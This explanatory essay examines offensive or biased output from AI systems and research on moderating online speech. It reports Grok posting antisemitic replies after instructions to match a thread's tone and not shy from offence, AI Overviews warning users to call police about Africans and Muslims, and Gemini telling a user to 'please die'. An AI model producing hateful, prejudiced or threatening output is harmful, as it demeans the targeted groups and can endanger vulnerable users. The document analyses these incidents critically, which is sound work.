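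That evening xAI said it was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the opening of a fuller explanation from 12 July, in which xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update had been active for 16 hours, and xAI said the language model itself was not the cause.

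The update had added old instructions to the text that Grok received with each request. xAI says it ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and "Reflect that in your response."
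- It should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

According to xAI, the instruction to match a post's tone made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The third line probably made this worse, because a bot that has to match the tone of a hateful post without repeating its content can only add something hateful of its own. A filter that looked for phrases copied from users might have caught some of Tay's tweets, but it would have missed Grok's replies.

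xAI's explanation is unusually specific, and experiments that remove one line at a time are a good way to find a cause. But the statement gives no figures from them. There was also another suspicious instruction. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That line is not among the three that xAI blamed, and it is unclear how much it contributed.

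The claim that the model was not at fault is also too generous, because instructions to be blunt and match the tone would not make every model praise Hitler. Giving the same three lines and threads to several models would test this. If only some of them produced hateful replies, the cause would be the combination of the instructions and the model's training.

Both companies also cited their users' behavior. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. But abusive users are common on public platforms, and after Tay, any company running a chatbot on one should have expected them. Laboratory tests had also found years earlier that chatbots agreed with offensive comments.

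### Google's warnings about groups of people

In August 2026, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, presented some groups as dangerous. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, followed up a Reddit user's discovery on 20 August. Their search for "I'm alone with an African" returned advice that, if they felt unsafe, they should lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. They got similar advice about Indians, but the suggestion for a British person was to make tea.

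Other users found more cases over the next few days:

| Person named in the search | Answer |
|---|---|
| Muslim | Leave or call 911 if you feel unsafe |
| Christian or Hindu | No similar warning |
| Algerian | Asked whether the user felt in danger, with police numbers |
| Italian | Mentioned charm and animated conversation |
| Haitian | Nationality makes no difference |

The results for Muslims, Christians and Hindus come from Mitra's (2026) *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*. Mitra, who researches search engines, points out that other people got harmful answers about other religions. Search results vary with the user, place and time, and Google may choose randomly among several answers. A screenshot is therefore good evidence that an answer appeared, and another person's failure to reproduce the answer casts little doubt on the screenshot.

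Google replied on X on 20 August that the results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It also told the news site Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag (Drecksler, 2026, *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*). This explains why a search with no mention of danger could produce emergency numbers, but not why the results differed between groups, since "I'm alone with a Brit" contains the same word. The name of the group must have affected either the flag or the answer written after it.

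Google also said that the problem was not specific to any one group. A search about someone from Virginia Beach gives this some support, since it still produced the warning after the answers about nationalities had become neutral. But a system can give a few unnecessary warnings about Americans and still treat Africans and Muslims worse overall.

The first fix was incomplete. The answers about nationalities changed after Futurism contacted Google, yet on 23 August the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted the comparison between an Algerian and an Italian. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that by 26 August the same searches produced generic replies or requests for more context. Asking for context is sensible because someone who types "I'm alone with him" may be in danger, and removing the emergency advice altogether could hurt them.

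In *AI Overviews*, its account of a 2024 episode of strange answers, Google said that it makes changes that cover broad sets of queries instead of only fixing them one by one. In July 2026, users compared Google's answers on whether it is acceptable to want only a white doctor or only a Black one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google blamed the websites the answer came from. Google still showed the answer at the top of its results, so it is responsible for checking what it takes from such sites.

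Most detectors would miss this kind of offence because none of the warnings contains a slur or an insult, and the advice to call for help if you feel unsafe is reasonable in itself. The offence to Africans lies in the difference between the answers about them and about the British. To find it, a developer has to run the same search with different groups and compare the results.

The French technology site Next ran this test on three chatbots: the standalone Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Hajdari reports that all three gave more favourable answers about Western nationalities than about several African ones, to varying degrees, and that all three treated Roma people as dangerous. Gemini responded this way to the bare statement, but Next had to rephrase it as a question to get such answers from ChatGPT and Claude. The comparison shows that all three models are prejudiced but that Gemini expresses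 the prejudice more readily.

### A masked slur restored

On 22 February 2026, John Davidson, a campaigner with Tourette's syndrome, involuntarily shouted the n-word at the BAFTA film awards while two Black actors from *Sinners* were on stage. A Google news alert about the incident, sent to some users, spelled out the word and linked to a Hollywood Reporter article. According to Mediaweek's *Google apologises for news alert about BAFTAs racial slur*, Google said its system had recognised a euphemism for the word on several web pages and put the word itself into the alert.

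Journalists had masked the slur in a form that readers would still understand, and the software unmasked it. It also removed the context, since a short phone alert has no room to explain who said the word or why. Free Press Journal's *Google Apologises For Racial N-Word News Alert In BAFTA Controversy Coverage* reports that Google's safety filters failed to trigger. Google removed the alert from users' devices and promised better safeguards for notifications. It would help if summarising software kept a word masked when its sources mask it.

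Google insisted that the error did not involve AI, but the OECD's *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the alert as AI-generated. AI wrote the entry's summary and its reasons for classifying the event, and neither mentions Google's denial. Google may be using a narrow definition of AI, since recognising a euphemism is a language task. Still, this entry could be counted as a language model's failure when the cause might have been a faulty lookup table, so anyone who counts incidents from such a database should check the operator's account of each one.

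### What incidents leave out

A good investigation can identify the cause of a failure, but operators don't always provide one. When Gemini told a user to "please die" in November 2024, Google said that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses and that it had acted to prevent similar ones, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. A relative of the user replied that such a message could push someone considering self-harm over the edge. Outsiders can't judge from Google's explanation whether the fix addressed the cause.

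These incidents also don't show how often the systems fail. Tay posted 96,000 tweets, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the offensive ones. Once the AI Overviews story spread, thousands of people deliberately searched for bad answers, and people were less likely to share harmless ones. Google or an outside auditor would need to check a random sample of real searches to estimate how often ordinary users see a racist answer.

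The failures that become public are mostly ones that people can easily see, such as a racist post that they can screenshot and share. A softened translation usually goes unnoticed, so incident records are likely to contain far more insults added by machines than removed by them, whatever the true proportions.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because it counts what happens to everyone in it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a prompt that appeared when a user was about to post an offensive reply. The prompt showed the draft without suggesting new wording and asked whether the user wanted to review it. The user could then edit the reply, delete it or post it unchanged.

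The trial ran for six weeks from 26 February 2021 and included 219,052 users. Users entered the trial the first time they wrote an English reply to someone else that a BERT-based classifier scored above a set threshold. Half of them then received prompts, at most two a day, and the other half received none. Before the trial, five people labelled each of 1,929 such replies, and most of the five considered the reply toxic in 95% of cases. About one prompt in 20 may therefore have gone to someone whose reply was not offensive.

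Most people posted the reply anyway:

| Response to a prompt | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Posted unchanged | 69% |
| Cancelled | 9% |
| Edited to be less offensive | about 8% |
| Edited, but equally offensive | about 13% |
| Edited to be more offensive | less than 1% |

The researchers estimated the three shares for edited replies by reading 100 edits. In 23 of these, the user had changed nothing of substance, and in 18 the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, which hardly makes a reply less insulting.

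Over the six weeks, users who got prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. They did not send significantly fewer replies overall, so the prompts did not seem to drive people out of conversations. By a rough calculation from the published counts, about three quarters of the reduction came from users cancelling or cleaning up offensive drafts, and the rest from users writing fewer of them.

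The paper gives two sizes for that second effect. Katsaros and colleagues write in their discussion that 20% fewer prompted users wrote five or more offensive drafts, but their table lists 8,232 users against 9,450, a difference of 12.9%. The table is probably right, since its numbers match the share of users with at least five offensive drafts reported elsewhere in the paper.

The prompts also had a small effect on other people. Among the replies that outsiders sent to the flagged tweets, 2.9% were offensive in the prompted group and 3.1% in the unprompted group. But prompted users were no less likely to delete tweets later, so there is no sign that the prompt kept them from posting tweets they would have regretted. Users were most likely to edit or cancel a tweet the first time they saw the prompt, and it became less effective with repetition.

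Twitter funded the study, and all three researchers worked there at the time, but the random assignment and large sample still make the main result fairly convincing. A more specific weakness is that the same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies. If it gave lower scores to disguised swear words, part of the measured reduction could be false. Users disguised swear words after about 4% of prompts, so this is unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

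Users kept control of what they meant, because any new words were their own. But the researchers did not measure whether the edited replies still made the same point, and users who cancelled a reply did not make their point. That matters if the prompt reaches someone who is answering abuse. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that people defending themselves may find the prompt unjustified.

### Suggested wording in arguments about guns

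A language model can go further and suggest the new wording. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,574 Americans in October 2022. They paired people who disagreed about gun laws to discuss the subject online. In a random half of the conversations, GPT-3 suggested new wording to one of the two people. As mentioned earlier, people replaced 899 of their messages with the suggested versions.

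The suggestions appeared at every other turn, whether or not the message was rude. The writer saw three alternatives. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one made the message more polite. The writer could send one of them, edit one before sending it, or keep the original.

The suggestions mainly benefited the other person in the conversation. People whose partner received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling heard and respected. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents on gun policy in general, and about 6 points more willing in conversations with four or more suggestions. The people who received the suggestions also became more respectful of opponents, but did not rate the conversations higher.

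The larger figure covers only the 44% of participants whose conversations reached the planned length. The researchers compared these participants with people in equally long conversations without suggestions, which is fair as long as the suggestions did not affect who stayed. Nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect.

The paper reports that people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or two thirds. But it also gives the total number of replaced messages as 899, exactly half of 1,798. If the lower figure is right, people accepted only about a third of the suggestions, which would still be a substantial share given that the messages were often not rude to begin with.

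The evidence that the writers kept their own meaning is weaker than the paper suggests. The mix of topics stayed much the same, but comparing topics would not detect a change of position, since "background checks save lives" and "background checks are useless" have the same topic. It is more reassuring that writers saw every suggestion before sending it, and that the assistant did not change people's views on gun laws more than an ordinary conversation did.

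About 60% of the accepted suggestions restated or acknowledged the other person's view, so they did more than remove rudeness. The paper's example of an acknowledgement is "I can see you care a lot about this issue", which a writer may be happy to send without having thought it. The partner then feels understood partly because of words the model wrote, and nobody told them that it wrote them. Competitions that score rewriting algorithms would penalize such additions, although in this setting they may have improved the conversation.

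### How often people abuse chatbots

Much of the offensive text that a chatbot receives is aimed at the chatbot. In November 2026 the company Searchable published an analysis of messages that American users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 8 million voluntarily shared messages. About a third of the users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot.

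This is a share of people, not messages, so someone who swore in one of 200 conversations that year would count among the third. The figure is therefore compatible with Cercas Curry and Rieser's finding of abuse in roughly 5% of conversations. People who agree to share their messages may also behave differently from those who don't.

Knowing what prompts hostile messages helps in designing a response. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that 52% of them came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (NEWStalk 870, 2026) reports that men used 33% more derogatory language than women.

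Users who insulted the chatbot got their problem solved 24% of the time, compared with 35% for those who did not. Bad answers may have led to the insults, because people swear when a conversation is already going badly, and hard problems produce more bad answers. This is at least as likely as the explanation in some news reports, that swearing makes the answers worse. Researchers could test the two explanations by sending chatbots the same requests with and without an insult.

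An Anthropic rule that took effect on 12 November 2026 forbids users from subjecting Claude to sustained and needless abuse or cruelty. Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, welcomed it, arguing that contempt for chatbots could spread to the way people treat each other, though the study did not test that. A rule against sustained abuse should not affect a user who swears once at a wrong answer. Users most often swear because of a wrong answer or a misread request, so the best reply is usually to correct the mistake without commenting on the language.
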